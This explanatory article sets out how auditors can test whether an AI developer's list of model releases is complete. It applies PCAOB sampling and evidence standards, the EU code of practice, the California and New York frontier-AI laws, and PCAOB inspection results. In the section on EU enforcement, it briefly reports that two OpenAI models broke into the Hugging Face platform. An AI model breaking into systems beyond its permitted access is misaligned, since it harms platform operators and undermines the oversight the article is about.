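# Reconciling AI developers' release inventories against independent records to test completeness

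## What is a release inventory, and why must it be complete?

A release inventory is an AI developer's own list of the model releases it made over a period, usually a year. For each release, it records the model's name and version, the date, and who got access. Developers that promise safety checks before every release use the list to keep track of those checks. Auditors who want to know whether the checks took place draw their samples from the same list, so they can never sample a release that is missing from it. To look for gaps, auditors compare the list with records kept for other purposes: the catalogue of models that customers can call through the developer's programming interface (API), billing data, the internal registry of model versions, changelogs, and public announcements.

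### Releases and the checks before them

A release is an event that makes a new or changed model available to users, whether they are the public, approved customers or the developer's own staff. One model can have several releases. For example, a developer might give a new model to its engineers in March, to twenty business customers in April and to everyone in June. The risks differ with each release, partly because the June users include people the developer knows nothing about.

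Changes to an existing model count as well. Developers often sell a fixed version of a model, called a snapshot, under a dated or numbered identifier. Next to it they offer an alias, a general name that points to one snapshot now and can point to another later. When staff repoint the alias, every customer who uses it gets a different model overnight, possibly with no new product name anywhere. (Two records can also describe one release under different names, and deciding when they do takes matching rules of its own.)

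A control is a step that should prevent or catch a failure. A release usually has three. In a capability evaluation, testers measure what the model can do in dangerous areas such as cyberattacks. In a sign-off, a named person uses that evidence to decide that the release may go ahead. The third control is a published safety report, often called a "system card" or "model card".

The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out one such sequence. The code is voluntary and was written by working groups chaired by Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio, Marietje Schaake and colleagues. Its safety chapter covers models that pose "systemic" risks. Before putting such a model on the market, a company that has signed the code identifies the risks, analyses each one, and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and repeats the process.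 It then writes a Model Report explaining why it accepted the risks and how it decided to proceed. The report must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. These samples help prevent companies from cherry-picking results within a report, but they don't help detect a release for which nobody wrote a report.

### How an auditor tests a release control

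Suppose a control requires a reviewer outside the product team to approve the evaluation results before each release. The population is every release that should have had this approval. The auditor gets a list of releases from the developer, picks some at random, and asks for evidence on each one: evaluation results dated before the release, an approval with a name and date, and the published report. A missing or late approval is an exception. The auditor uses the share of exceptions in the sample to estimate the share across the list.

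The estimate applies only to the releases on the list, which may not be all of the developer's releases. Suppose a developer's inventory for the year lists 38 releases, while its other records together show 46. All 38 listed releases had a safety review, but 3 of the 8 unlisted ones did not. An auditor who checks every row of the inventory will report no failures, even though the true failure rate is 3 in 46, or about 6.5%.

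A bigger sample cannot repair this. If the auditor had drawn just 10 releases at random from the full 46, the chance of hitting at least one of the 3 unreviewed releases would have been

1 − (36 × 35 × 34) / (46 × 45 × 44) ≈ 53%,

where the fraction is the chance that all 3 fall among the 36 releases left undrawn. With 38 random draws from the full 46, the chance rises to about 99.6%. With 38 draws from the invented developer's own inventory it is zero.

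Omitted releases may differ from listed ones, so a result for the list may not be even roughly right for all releases. If a single internal form both adds a release to the inventory and schedules its safety review, a team that skips the form skips both. In the invented case, 3 of the 8 omitted releases lacked a review, compared with none of the 38 listed releases.

### Completeness, accuracy and the direction of a test

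Auditors have settled words for these problems, and they are easy to mix up.

An inventory is complete if it lists every release that belongs on it. If customers could buy access to a small model from May onwards and the inventory has no row for it, the inventory is incomplete. Accuracy is a separate requirement that the details of each entry be correct. If a row dates a release to 3 June but customers had the model from 20 May, the inventory includes the release but gives the wrong date. A review on 1 June then appears to be on time when it was twelve days late.

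Information produced by the entity (IPE) is data or reports that the audited organisation creates and the auditor relies on. One example is a spreadsheet of the year's releases that a program manager exports from a deployment tool and emails to the auditor. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets standards for auditors of US-listed companies, calls it "information produced by the company", and its standards cover in detail when an auditor may rely on it.

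Tracing tests completeness by starting from an outside record. The auditor picks an item, such as a model identifier in the API catalogue, and searches the inventory for it. In vouching, the auditor picks a row from the inventory, such as a coding model with a release date of 3 June, and looks for an announcement or deployment log that proves the model was released on that date. This tests existence and accuracy, but not completeness. An auditor could vouch all 38 rows of the invented developer's inventory and find every one genuine without discovering the 8 releases missing from it.

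### Who would run the test, and with what access

Internal auditors are closest to the records. They work for the developer, which is an obvious weakness, but it also means that with management's backing they can query the billing system and the model registry themselves instead of waiting for an export. One way for a company to meet the EU code's measure on responsibilities includes making someone, such as a head of internal audit, responsible for providing assurance to the board, with support from an internal audit function. Management bodies must also oversee the resources that such people get, including "access to information and knowledge".

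Outside assessors are independent but currently have much less access. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) found that most third-party assessments rely on public information and publicly accessible products, and that developers who grant more access usually do so through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. They propose audits with secure access to non-public material, including governance records, staff interviews and the allocation of computing power. An unlisted release would leave traces in this sort of material.

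Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best of current practice, and at the lower levels assessors rely more heavily on information from the developer. They could rule out significant deception by the developer only at the highest level, and the top two levels are not yet feasible. An assessor at the lowest level would probably have to accept the developer's release list largely unchecked. The proposal also sensibly calls for new releases to trigger fresh reviews, but an assessor who learns of releases only from the developer will review only the ones the developer discloses.

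Illinois will soon require annual independent audits of the largest AI companies' safety practices under Senate Bill 315 (Edinger, 2026, *Illinois' Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*). The governor signed the bill on 6 July 2026 (ABC7 Chicago, 2026, *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law*).

Regulators have legal powers in place of contracts. The EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, began enforcing the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, as Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) had said it would. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that the office can request documents, evaluate models and obtain access to them, order corrective measures, and impose fines. Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) puts the maximum fine at 3% of global turnover or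 €15 million.

The office has started to use these powers. Mätzler reported in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that it sent its first formal requests on 24 August. But a power to request documents is most useful to an official who already knows what to ask about. 高 reported that after two OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's rapporteur on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post.

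### Legal duties that attach to each release

*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison by the American Enterprise Institute think tank, counted three states with frontier-AI laws by October 2026: California, New York and Illinois. The California and New York laws require a developer to publish a report when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The EU code also calls for a report on each model it covers, but that report goes to the AI Office and need not be public.

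California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) is in force. Under Business and Professions Code section 22757.12, a developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The report gives the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the role of outside evaluators.

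The law's definitions determine which releases this covers. *California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025), which reproduces the full text, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning, and a large developer as one with annual revenue above $500 million. To "deploy" a model is to make it available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. A customer preview that begins as an evaluation but gradually turns into everyday use would therefore become a deployment at some point, and someone at the developer has to notice when that happens.

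California may add to these duties. The Governor of California's press release *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (18 November 2026) announced next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight.

New York's duty takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the law on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's client alert. The per-release duty in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* follows California's almost word for word, with the same definition of "deploy". An earlier version of the bill also had a $100 million threshold for training costs, but the final one covers the same models as California's law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*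 (2026). One list should therefore serve both states. A large developer that fails to publish a required report in New York risks a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

Under the EU code, a signatory gives the AI Office its Model Report by the time the model goes on the market. It can take up to 15 more business days if it sends an interim report and the office accepts that it is acting in good faith. For its most capable models, it must normally send an update at least every six months, even without a new release.

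The same event can count as a release under one text and not under another:

| Event | California and New York | EU code |
|---|---|---|
| A new frontier model goes on sale | Transparency report before or at deployment | Full risk assessment first, then a Model Report to the AI Office |
| Further training changes a model already on sale | New report only if the model is "substantially modified" | Full assessment and updated report before the change reaches the market, if it materially undermines the case for accepting the risk |
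| Staff start to use a new model widely | No public report, but large developers send the state regular summaries of any internal-use risk assessments | Risk assessment continues during development; Model Report due when the model goes on the market |
| A model below 10^26 operations goes on sale | No report | Model Report only if the model counts as posing systemic risk |

To comply with each duty, a developer must be able to name every event that triggers it, and regulators do not start with their own count. New York will require large developers to file a disclosure statement with names, addresses, owners and contacts. The act does not require a list of models, although the new state office that runs the scheme can ask for more. California receives incident reports and the internal-use summaries. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes California's approach as trusting companies to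 design and disclose their own safety practices while government bodies verify the claims. A claim such as "we assessed every model before deployment" is hard to verify without knowing how many models there were. It is also risky to make, because both states forbid large developers to make materially false or misleading statements about compliance with their own safety frameworks, unless the statements are made in good faith and are reasonable in the circumstances. It seems to be an open question whether a developer can reasonably say "every model" based on an untested list.

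The phrase "substantially modified" causes another difficulty, because under both state laws each large developer's own framework describes how it decides when a model has changed enough to need a new report. An auditor can review that judgement only if the inventory also lists the changes the developer considered too small to report. If staff enter a release only once its report exists, checking releases against reports will never find a missing report.

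## Why can the list not prove its own completeness, and what do auditing standards require?

Any sample from the invented developer's inventory shows no failures, because the 3 unreviewed releases have no row in it. How wrong that answer is depends on how much the list omits and on how different the omitted releases are. Let w be the share of all releases missing from the list, p_L the failure rate among listed releases, and p_O the failure rate among omitted ones. The true rate is then

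p = (1 − w) × p_L + w × p_O,

which differs from p_L, the only rate the auditor can estimate from the list, by w × (p_O − p_L). For the invented developer, w is 8/46, p_L is 0 and p_O is 3/8, so the difference is 3/46, or about 6.5%. The sample size appears nowhere in this expression. Drawing more rows only gives a more precise estimate of p_L.

Suppose all 38 releases on the list had reviews, and the auditor has learned that 8 more are missing from it but has not yet looked into them. The true rate of skipped reviews could be anywhere from zero, if all 8 had reviews, to 8/46, or about 17%, if none did. An auditor who doesn't know how many releases are missing can't put a useful upper limit on the rate.

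A list sometimes shows signs of missing releases. If the deployment tool numbers releases automatically and the inventory jumps from 16 to 18, someone probably deleted or withheld a row. An empty month is also worth asking about if the developer normally ships every week. But these checks catch only releases that entered the process and later dropped out of the list. If a team releases something without using the tool, the numbering has no gap, because the tool assigns 17 to the next release it handles.

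### Sampling: AS 2315

Paragraph .17 of the PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the standard on audit sampling, addresses this problem in financial audits. The auditor should determine that the population being sampled suits the purpose of the test. Sampling recorded items cannot reveal that an account is too low because items were left out. To detect such an understatement, the auditor should select from a source that includes the omitted items.

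The paragraph's examples are unrecorded sales and unrecorded purchases. A company that ships goods without recording the sale reports too little revenue, and checking recorded sales will not reveal it. But the warehouse produces a shipping document for each load, so the auditor can sample those documents and look for the matching sales. For unrecorded purchases, the auditor can sample payments made after the end of the period and check whether the company already owed the money when the period ended. This works because suppliers want to be paid even if nobody entered their bills. For an AI developer, the identifiers of the models that customers can call would serve the same purpose as the shipping documents.

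Paragraph .17 concerns substantive tests, which look for errors in the amounts in the accounts. Checking whether a reviewer approved each release is a test of a control, which a separate part of the standard covers. The auditor should consider the characteristics of the population (paragraph .31), and every item in it should have an opportunity to be selected (paragraph .39). A release omitted from the list has no such opportunity, so paragraph .39 fits release reviews more closely, though .17 has the clearer example.

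Paragraph .11 explains why testing all 38 rows doesn't show that the list is complete. Sampling risk is the chance that a sample doesn't resemble the whole, and it shrinks as the sample grows. Nonsampling risk is the chance of reaching a wrong conclusion for any other reason, including choosing a procedure that cannot answer the question. An auditor can examine every item without reducing this risk. For instance, auditors often write to a company's customers to confirm the debts on its books, but they cannot rely on those letters to reveal unrecorded debts.

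An amendment to paragraph .11 takes effect on 15 December 2026, but it changes nothing of substance here. The new text drops a reference to an older standard and keeps the example about unrecorded debts. The PCAOB (2024) adopted it along with QC 1000, a quality-control standard for audit firms. Bramwell (2026), in *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'*, reported that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which must approve the PCAOB's standards, had given QC 1000 its final approval.

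AS 2315 also shows how much an incomplete list can distort an auditor's conclusion. Before testing a control, auditors set a tolerable rate, the highest failure rate at which they could still rely on the control as planned. The PCAOB suggests that 5% or less might be reasonable where the auditor relies heavily on the sample. In its example, finding no failures in 60 items supports the conclusion that the true rate is below 5%. If the true rate were exactly 5%, the chance of finding none in 60 items would be only 0.95^60, or about 4.6%.

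That reasoning holds only if the 60 items come from the whole population. At the invented developer, the rate among known releases is 6.5%, so an auditor with a 5% limit would pass a control that should fail. A few omissions are enough to cause this. If a developer listed 38 reviewed releases and left out 3 unreviewed ones, the rate would be 3 in 41, or 7.3%.

The rule on missing paperwork adds to the incentive to omit releases. Under paragraph .40, if the auditor selects an item and cannot test it, perhaps because the file is missing, the auditor should ordinarily count it as a failure. A developer that can't produce the review for a release can therefore avoid a failure by leaving that release off the list, unless someone tests completeness.

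### Evidence: AS 1105

PCAOB's *AS 1105*, the standard on audit evidence, defines completeness in paragraph .11 as the inclusion of everything that should be in the financial statements. Under paragraph .07, the relevance of evidence depends partly on whether the auditor designed the test to find overstatement (recorded items that aren't real) or understatement (real items that weren't recorded). Vouching tests for overstatement, so even excellent evidence from it is not relevant to completeness.

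Paragraph .08 ranks evidence by reliability. Evidence from a knowledgeable source outside the company is generally more reliable than evidence from inside it, and evidence the auditor obtains directly is more reliable than evidence obtained indirectly. An auditor who queries the developer's API and saves the list of available models has stronger evidence than a screenshot from the product team. A cloud company that resells the models is an even better source, since it is independent and knows what it sells. A journalist who covers the developer is also independent, but may not know about a preview released to twenty customers.

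Company data is also more reliable when the company has effective controls over it. Under paragraph .05, more evidence cannot make up for poor quality. If a program manager exports the same spreadsheet in January, April and July, the auditor has three copies of one person's view of what counts as a release. Asking that manager whether the list is complete is not enough either. Under a note to paragraph .17, auditors cannot conclude whether a control works just by asking company staff.

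Under the central rule, in paragraph .10, an auditor who uses information produced by the company should test either its accuracy and completeness or the controls over them. The auditor should also evaluate whether the information is precise and detailed enough for the purpose. Suppose an inventory has one row for a model family, dated May, but the developer sold four snapshots of it between May and November. The inventory might be complete as a list of families, but an auditor couldn't use it to check whether each snapshot had a review.

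### Testing the list or testing the controls

To test the list's completeness directly, the auditor traces items from another record to the list. This is enough if the other record covers every kind of release in the audit's scope, for the whole period, in enough detail to tell one release from another. A public catalogue might work for models on general sale but would miss a model that only staff can use. The auditor has to repeat the test next year because the result applies only to the period tested.

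Direct testing works even at a company with weak controls. When the PCAOB revised AS 1105 in 2024, several commenters worried that auditors would have to test internal controls before relying on any company data. The board replied that it did not intend to require this, according to the SEC's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board; Notice of Filing of Proposed Rules* (2024). A young developer whose inventory is a spreadsheet that one person updates from memory can still have a complete list, but the auditor can't infer completeness from the way the developer made it.

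To test the controls, the auditor looks for whatever prevents a release from being left off the list. The best candidate would be a deployment system that blocks all user access to a model until the model is in the inventory. PCAOB's *AS 2201*, which covers audits of a company's internal control over financial reporting, requires the auditor to test both whether a control would work if staff ran it as intended (paragraph .42) and whether it actually operated that way (paragraph .44).

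To test the gate's design, the auditor would map every path by which a model can reach users. If engineers can repoint an alias with a different tool, the gate does not cover alias changes, and evidence that it operates as designed will not fix that. To test the gate's operation, the auditor could try to deploy a dummy model without an inventory entry, inspect the gate's settings for the whole period, and review the log of emergency overrides. Paragraph .50 ranks such tests by how much evidence they normally produce, from least to most: inquiry, observation, inspection of documents, and re-performance, where the auditor carries out the control independently.

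Testing the controls is enough when every release path goes through the gate, the gate operated all year, and the few people who can bypass it leave a record when they do. Probably few developers could show all of this, so it is safer to combine control testing with tracing. An auditor might test the gate and then trace items from one independent record to the list. Finding an unlisted release that the gate should have caught would be evidence of a weakness in the gate as well as a gap in the list.

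Under paragraph .39 of AS 2201, the auditor should test the controls that matter to the conclusion about whether the company's controls address the risk. Under paragraph .41, a control's label is irrelevant to that decision. Suppose the conclusion is that every release had a safety review. That depends on both the review itself and the controls that keep the list of releases complete. Staff might label the latter "release administration", but an auditor who doesn't test them has no basis for concluding that every release was reviewed.

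The same applies when the developer's own staff rely on the list. If a safety lead checks each quarter that every release in the inventory has a report, that control can only be as reliable as the inventory. PCAOB inspectors have cited auditors under .39 for this kind of gap. In one audit described in PCAOB's *2025 Inspection KPMG LLP* (2026), the firm tested a control over access to recovery information but no controls over the accuracy and completeness of the reports that staff used to operate it.

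### Outside records that pass through the developer's hands

Auditors often receive outside evidence through the company they are auditing. For example, a cloud reseller may send the developer a monthly usage report, which the developer then forwards to the auditor. Paragraph .10A of AS 1105, which applies to fiscal years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, covers this situation. The auditor should find out where the information came from, how the company received and stored it, and what changes the company made. The auditor should then either test the file for modifications and judge their effect, or test the company's controls over how it handles the file.

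Modifications vary in importance. In the SEC notice, the PCAOB gives the example of a company that converts dates from the European to the American format, a change that may do no harm. Deleting or altering a customer's details or the quantity of a product may well make the information unreliable. Deletion is the main concern for a completeness test, because if the developer removes one model from the reseller's report, every remaining line still matches the original. The auditor will notice the deletion only by starting from the reseller's copy and looking for each line in the developer's.

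*Examples of Evaluating the Reliability of External Information Provided by the Company* (2025), by the PCAOB's staff, includes two worked examples that apply well here. In the first, a company receives customer payment data through an automatic feed from its bank and converts it for its own accounting system. The auditor can compare a selection of payments with bank statements whose reliability the auditor has already evaluated, or test the controls over the feed. In the second, the company supplies a file of tax rates, and the auditor compares it with the rates on the tax authorities' websites. Looking up a reseller's public model page would be the equivalent check for a release inventory, and takes minutes.

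In one case the staff describe, an auditor may skip this separate testing because the risk is low, the company stores its suppliers' invoices exactly as they arrive, and there is no more than a remote possibility that anyone has changed them in a way that matters. It would be a mistake to apply this exception to a release reconciliation, because the auditor wants the outside record in case the developer has left something out, carelessly or on purpose, and the developer supplies the file.

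Under paragraph .29, if evidence from one source is inconsistent with evidence from another, the auditor should do the work necessary to resolve the matter and determine whether it affects other parts of the audit. At the invented developer, the inventory gives a count of 38 and the other records give 46. The auditor can't settle this by preferring the official list, because each of the 8 extra items needs an explanation. If the explanation is that staff often forget to update the inventory, the dates and version numbers in the existing rows become doubtful too.

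Agreement between records can also mislead. Some commenters asked the PCAOB whether it is enough for an auditor to match an entire population by computer, such as quantities invoiced against quantities shipped, and find no differences. The board declined to give a general yes. It explains in the SEC notice that both sets of figures in that example come from the company, so the auditor may also need to examine a sample of outside information, such as customers' purchase orders. Similarly, a developer's model registry and release inventory might agree because one script fills in both.

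### Whom the standards bind

None of these paragraphs binds a reviewer of AI safety. The PCAOB writes them for audits of US-listed companies' accounts and, in AS 2201, of the controls behind those accounts. If an AI developer listed its shares in New York, its auditors would have to apply AS 1105 to its sales figures, but the standard would not require them to ask whether anyone had reviewed a model's ability to assist cyberattacks. A safety assessor can adopt the same rules voluntarily or by contract, and should then name the paragraphs, because "consistent with PCAOB standards" would be too vague outside a financial audit.

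Internal auditors have their own rules, which apply to any subject they audit, including safety. Their professional body, the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), issued its current Global Internal Audit Standards on 9 January 2024, and they took effect a year later, according to IIA's *The IPPF*. The relevant standard is 14.1, titled "Gathering Information for Analyses and Evaluation" in IFACI's *Appendix How to implement the GIAS in the european public sector* (2025). Eduyush's *Audit Sampling Methods*, a guide from a training company, says this standard requires sufficient, reliable and relevant evidence, and adds that the standards do not prescribe a sampling method. Internal auditors therefore have more freedom than PCAOB auditors, but they also have to justify more of their choices. An auditor at the invented developer who used an untested list to report on "all releases" would struggle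 to call that evidence sufficient.

Outside accountants would naturally use ISAE 3000 (Revised), the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board's general standard for assurance on subjects other than historical financial information. It requires the practitioner to consider whether information is relevant and reliable before using it as evidence, and to decide what further work is necessary when two sources conflict. It also distinguishes reasonable assurance, where the practitioner does enough work to give a positive opinion, from limited assurance, where the practitioner does less and typically reports that nothing came to light to suggest a material problem. If the release list is untested, a limited assurance statement is easy to make but provides very little evidence that the list is complete.

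ISAE 3000 also uses "completeness" in a different sense, to describe the criteria against which the practitioner measures the subject. These criteria must leave out nothing that could reasonably affect the decisions of the report's users. A definition of "release" that excludes models used only by staff might fail this requirement even if the list contained every release that met the definition.

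### Do financial-audit methods suit AI safety?

The case for borrowing the completeness test from financial auditing is strong, because its logic does not depend on money. An auditor cannot find a missing sale or a missing model by checking the items that are present. The AI auditor also has far fewer items to check. A large company may record millions of sales, which is why financial auditors sample, whereas the invented developer had 46 known releases in a year. Paragraph .24 of AS 1105 says an auditor may choose to test an entire population, for example when the audit procedure can be automated effectively, but an auditor could compare 46 identifiers with a list by hand.

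Tolerable rates from financial auditing are a poor fit for AI releases. Financial auditors can tolerate some failures because small errors in accounts tend to stay small, and auditors can add them up and compare the total with an amount that would matter to investors. A note to paragraph .48 of AS 2201 accepts that a control can be effective without working every time. Unreviewed releases can't be added up in this way. Two of the invented developer's 3 might be minor updates to a translation model while the third is its most capable system, and "6.5% of releases" would not distinguish the minor updates from the serious omission. Under paragraph .07 of AS 2315, when the consequences of a wrong decision are too serious to accept the uncertainty of a sample, the auditor's only alternative is to examine everything.

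A harder problem is the lack of counterparties for internal releases. When a company sells something, the buyer and the bank both have records of it, so the auditor can check with people who have no reason to help the company hide the sale. When a developer gives a new model to its own engineers, outsiders may never know. The registry entry, the access log and the inventory row all come from the same company, and under paragraph .08 of AS 1105 they are weaker evidence than an outsider's records. A safety auditor can partly make up for this by extracting the data directly from the systems, but will rarely have evidence of internal releases as good as a bank's confirmation.

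The completeness test in accounting also relies on an agreed framework that determines which transactions belong in the accounts. AI developers have no shared equivalent. Since California and New York leave each large developer to set its own test for a "substantially modified" model, two developers could make the same change and only one would list it. This is a reason to define "release" before the test begins, with examples of what falls outside the definition. It is a weak reason to skip the test, because the lack of a definition also makes the developer's own claim to have reviewed every release meaningless.

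The most serious objection is that a well-audited process can make people feel safer than they should. Suppose the invented developer adds the 8 missing releases to its list and carries out the 3 missing reviews. Its inventory is now complete and every release has a review, though 3 came too late, but the reviews might all be poor. Under paragraph .42 of AS 2201, the auditor should judge whether a control could work if staff carried it out as prescribed. An accountant can usually judge this for a financial control. Judging whether two days of testing would reveal that a model can help someone attack a power grid requires specialists in AI evaluation, and they don't yet agree on the answer.

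## How often is this test skipped, and how often are such lists incomplete?

Financial auditors have to test the company data they rely on, and PCAOB inspectors regularly find audits where they didn't. It is harder to say how often AI developers' release lists are incomplete, because outsiders have had little access to check them. The closest evidence comes from public auditors who examined governments' lists of their own AI systems.

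### How often auditors skip the test

When PCAOB inspectors think they have found a fault in an audit, they send the audit firm a comment form. The PCAOB staff paper *Inspection Observations Related to Auditor Use of Data and Reports* (2024) covers forms from the 2021 and 2022 inspection cycles. In each cycle, about 17% of the forms involved auditors who had not done enough to test the accuracy and completeness of data, or the controls over it.

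The 17% is a share of comment forms, not of audits. If inspectors reviewed 200 audits and wrote 100 forms, 17 forms would involve untested data, from at most 17 audits (8.5%). If they wrote 400 forms, 68 would involve untested data, from at most 68 audits (34%).

Besides incomplete lists, the figure covers doubts about accuracy, and it includes data from outside companies, such as those that keep pension records. But the staff also describe auditors who picked items to test from company data without doing enough to establish that the data was complete, which is the same fault as sampling from an untested release inventory. The staff give the example of a list of the fixed assets a company added during the year. An auditor who doesn't test that list may miss errors or fictitious additions. The paper has no separate count of this fault, so 17% is best read as an upper limit on its share of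 the forms.

A year later, the PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025) still included a similar example among common faults, in which an audit team tested whether a company's stock existed but not whether the stock list was accurate and complete.

### The inspection reports of August 2026

On 13 August 2026 the PCAOB published the results of its 2025 inspections of six large US audit firms. Each report gives the number of audits with a serious deficiency, meaning the firm signed its opinion without enough evidence to support it.

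Some of these deficiencies involve auditors using data in their own tests of the accounts without first testing the data, as an AI auditor would by sampling from an untested release inventory. Others involve auditors not testing the controls over reports that a company's staff rely on. In an AI audit, such a report could be the inventory a safety lead uses for a quarterly check.

The table shows how many audits had each deficiency, out of all the audits inspected at that firm.

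| Deficiency | Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controls over data the company used | KPMG | 8 of 58 | 5 of 64 | 3 of 64 |
| | EY | 9 of 59 | 10 of 64 | 1 of 64 |
| | Grant Thornton | 2 of 28 | 6 of 27 | 2 of 27 |
| Data the auditor used | Deloitte | 3 of 56 | 2 of 63 | 1 of 64 |
| | EY | 8 of 59 | 5 of 64 | 1 of 64 |
| | Grant Thornton | 3 of 28 | 2 of 27 | 5 of 27 |
| | BDO | 9 of 29 | 6 of 30 | 5 of 29 |

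KPMG's record is slightly worse than it looks in the table, because the deficiency in testing controls can arise only when the auditor gives an opinion on the company's internal controls as well as its accounts. The PCAOB reviewed 52 such audits at KPMG in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 56 in 2025, so the rate fell from about 15% to 9% and then 5%. EY improved later and more abruptly, from 10 audits with this deficiency in 2024 to one in 2025 (PCAOB, 2026).

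The pattern was different at the two smaller firms. At Grant Thornton, the PCAOB (2026) found more audits that relied on untested data in 2025 than in either earlier year. At BDO, the PCAOB (2026) found fewer, but still 5 of 29. In 2025, 10 of the two firms' 56 inspected audits (about 18%) had this deficiency. Most AI safety assessors are far smaller than either firm, and no equivalent of the PCAOB inspects their work, so there is little reason to expect them to do better.

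Each report lists only the most frequent kinds of deficiency, so a firm missing from part of the table may still have had deficiencies of that kind. The PCAOB (2026) found serious deficiencies in 6 of PwC's 64 audits, but neither kind in the table was common enough to be listed in the firm's report.

### The cases closest to a release inventory

KPMG's audit of Issuer F, an industrial company the PCAOB identifies only by letter, is the closest match to a safety review before release. The company used an IT system to record its long-lived assets, and staff had to test and approve changes to the system before they went live. KPMG selected this control for testing but did not evaluate how the person responsible checked that each change had been properly tested and approved. Inspectors also found KPMG's testing of an automated purchasing control insufficient because that control used data from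 the same system.

KPMG made a second mistake at Issuer F that an AI auditor could easily repeat. The company had a control over changes that was meant to keep certain budget reports accurate and complete. KPMG asked whether the control covered those reports but did not check the answer. An AI auditor would make the same mistake by asking a release manager whether the deployment gate covers alias changes and recording the answer without checking it.

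Issuer B, a financial company, held customers' assets, which were protected by passwords stored on mobile devices. It kept recovery information in case the devices failed, and reviewed who had access to that information. KPMG tested this review but, as the previous section described, did not test any controls over the reports the reviewers used. If a report had left out someone with access, the reviewers could have approved every name on it and missed that person.

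KPMG tested another of Issuer B's controls, over transactions, only after the year had ended, and did not check whether the control had changed by then. Similarly, a test showing that a deployment gate works in January is weak evidence that it worked for releases made the previous June.

The audit committee of Issuer G, another financial company, had approved a plan for an independent review of loan ratings in specified lending units. The reviewers did not finish all of those units, and KPMG, the company's auditor, did not take this into account when it tested whether the control worked. An auditor could have found the gap by comparing the plan with the completed reviews.

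PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026) describes a simpler failure. Deloitte's Issuer B, a materials company unrelated to KPMG's Issuer B, recorded revenue after subtracting customer discounts. Deloitte had identified revenue as a fraud risk, but it used a company-produced report to test one discount programme without testing the report's accuracy or the controls over it. The inspectors mentioned only accuracy, but completeness matters too, because discounts left out of the accounts would overstate revenue.

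In two audits by Grant Thornton, the companies based some of their revenue on hours that their staff had recorded in a time system. The PCAOB found that Grant Thornton had used those hours in its own tests without adequately testing whether they were accurate and complete.

For one of these companies, Grant Thornton also tested a control that covered only shipments above a certain value, but no controls over smaller ones. An AI developer could have a similar gap if its inventory, and the safety review that depends on it, covered only changes the developer considered substantial.

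In a third case, Grant Thornton tested a company's main type of revenue using only transactions the firm had initiated itself, and tested none of the revenue from the company's regular customers. An auditor who tested a deployment gate only with dummy releases would make a similar mistake. A blocked dummy model is evidence that the gate can work, but the auditor still has to examine the year's real releases.

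### What the inspection rates can support

These rates can't be applied to audits in general, because inspectors mostly choose audits they expect to be difficult. Of the 64 KPMG audits in 2025, the PCAOB selected 48 for their risk, 12 at random and 4 for a team that studies particular topics. All eight audits with serious deficiencies were among the 48. But inspectors look at only part of each audit and can miss faults elsewhere.

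The selection effect also varies from year to year. In a staff update, PCAOB staff expected serious deficiencies in about 19% of the randomly selected audits from 2024, compared with 37% of those selected for risk. For 2023 the figures were 39% and 40%, so selecting for risk made almost no difference. No standard correction can therefore convert the published rates into a rate for all audits. The PCAOB warns against treating an inspection report as a "balanced report card".

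A serious deficiency in an audit also doesn't show that the accounts were wrong. Inspectors see the auditor's files and the company's public disclosures, but have no direct access to the company's management or books. Audit firms often do more work after a finding, which may confirm the original opinion or uncover an error. The six firms had 39 audits with serious deficiencies in 2025, and only one company restated its accounts in connection with the inspection. That restatement concerned expected losses on businesses the company planned to sell, not an incomplete list.

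The same distinction applies to a release inventory. If the invented developer's list had contained all 46 releases, an auditor who never tested its completeness would have reached the right answer by luck, but the audit would have been just as deficient.

### Why did the rate of serious deficiencies fall?

Ho and Flook (2026) reported in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* that the combined rate of serious deficiencies of all kinds at the Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) was 26% in 2023, 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025 (20 of 256 audits). EY's rate fell from 28% to 5% in a single year.

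EY told Ho and Flook that this was the direct result of a $1 billion investment in technology and talent. The PCAOB's staff had credited the earlier improvement in 2024 to changes such as more on-site work, more training for less experienced staff, and closer supervision. The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026) also treats the lower rates as a sign of meaningful progress, but the center represents the audit profession and is not a neutral source.

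George Kramer, who spent 12 years in the PCAOB's legal office, doubts that better auditing explains the whole fall. In *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), he calculated that if the earlier trend had continued, the 2025 rate would have been 14% or 17%, depending on the starting year. He put the odds that chance alone caused the fall from 20% to 8% at 1 in 14,000.

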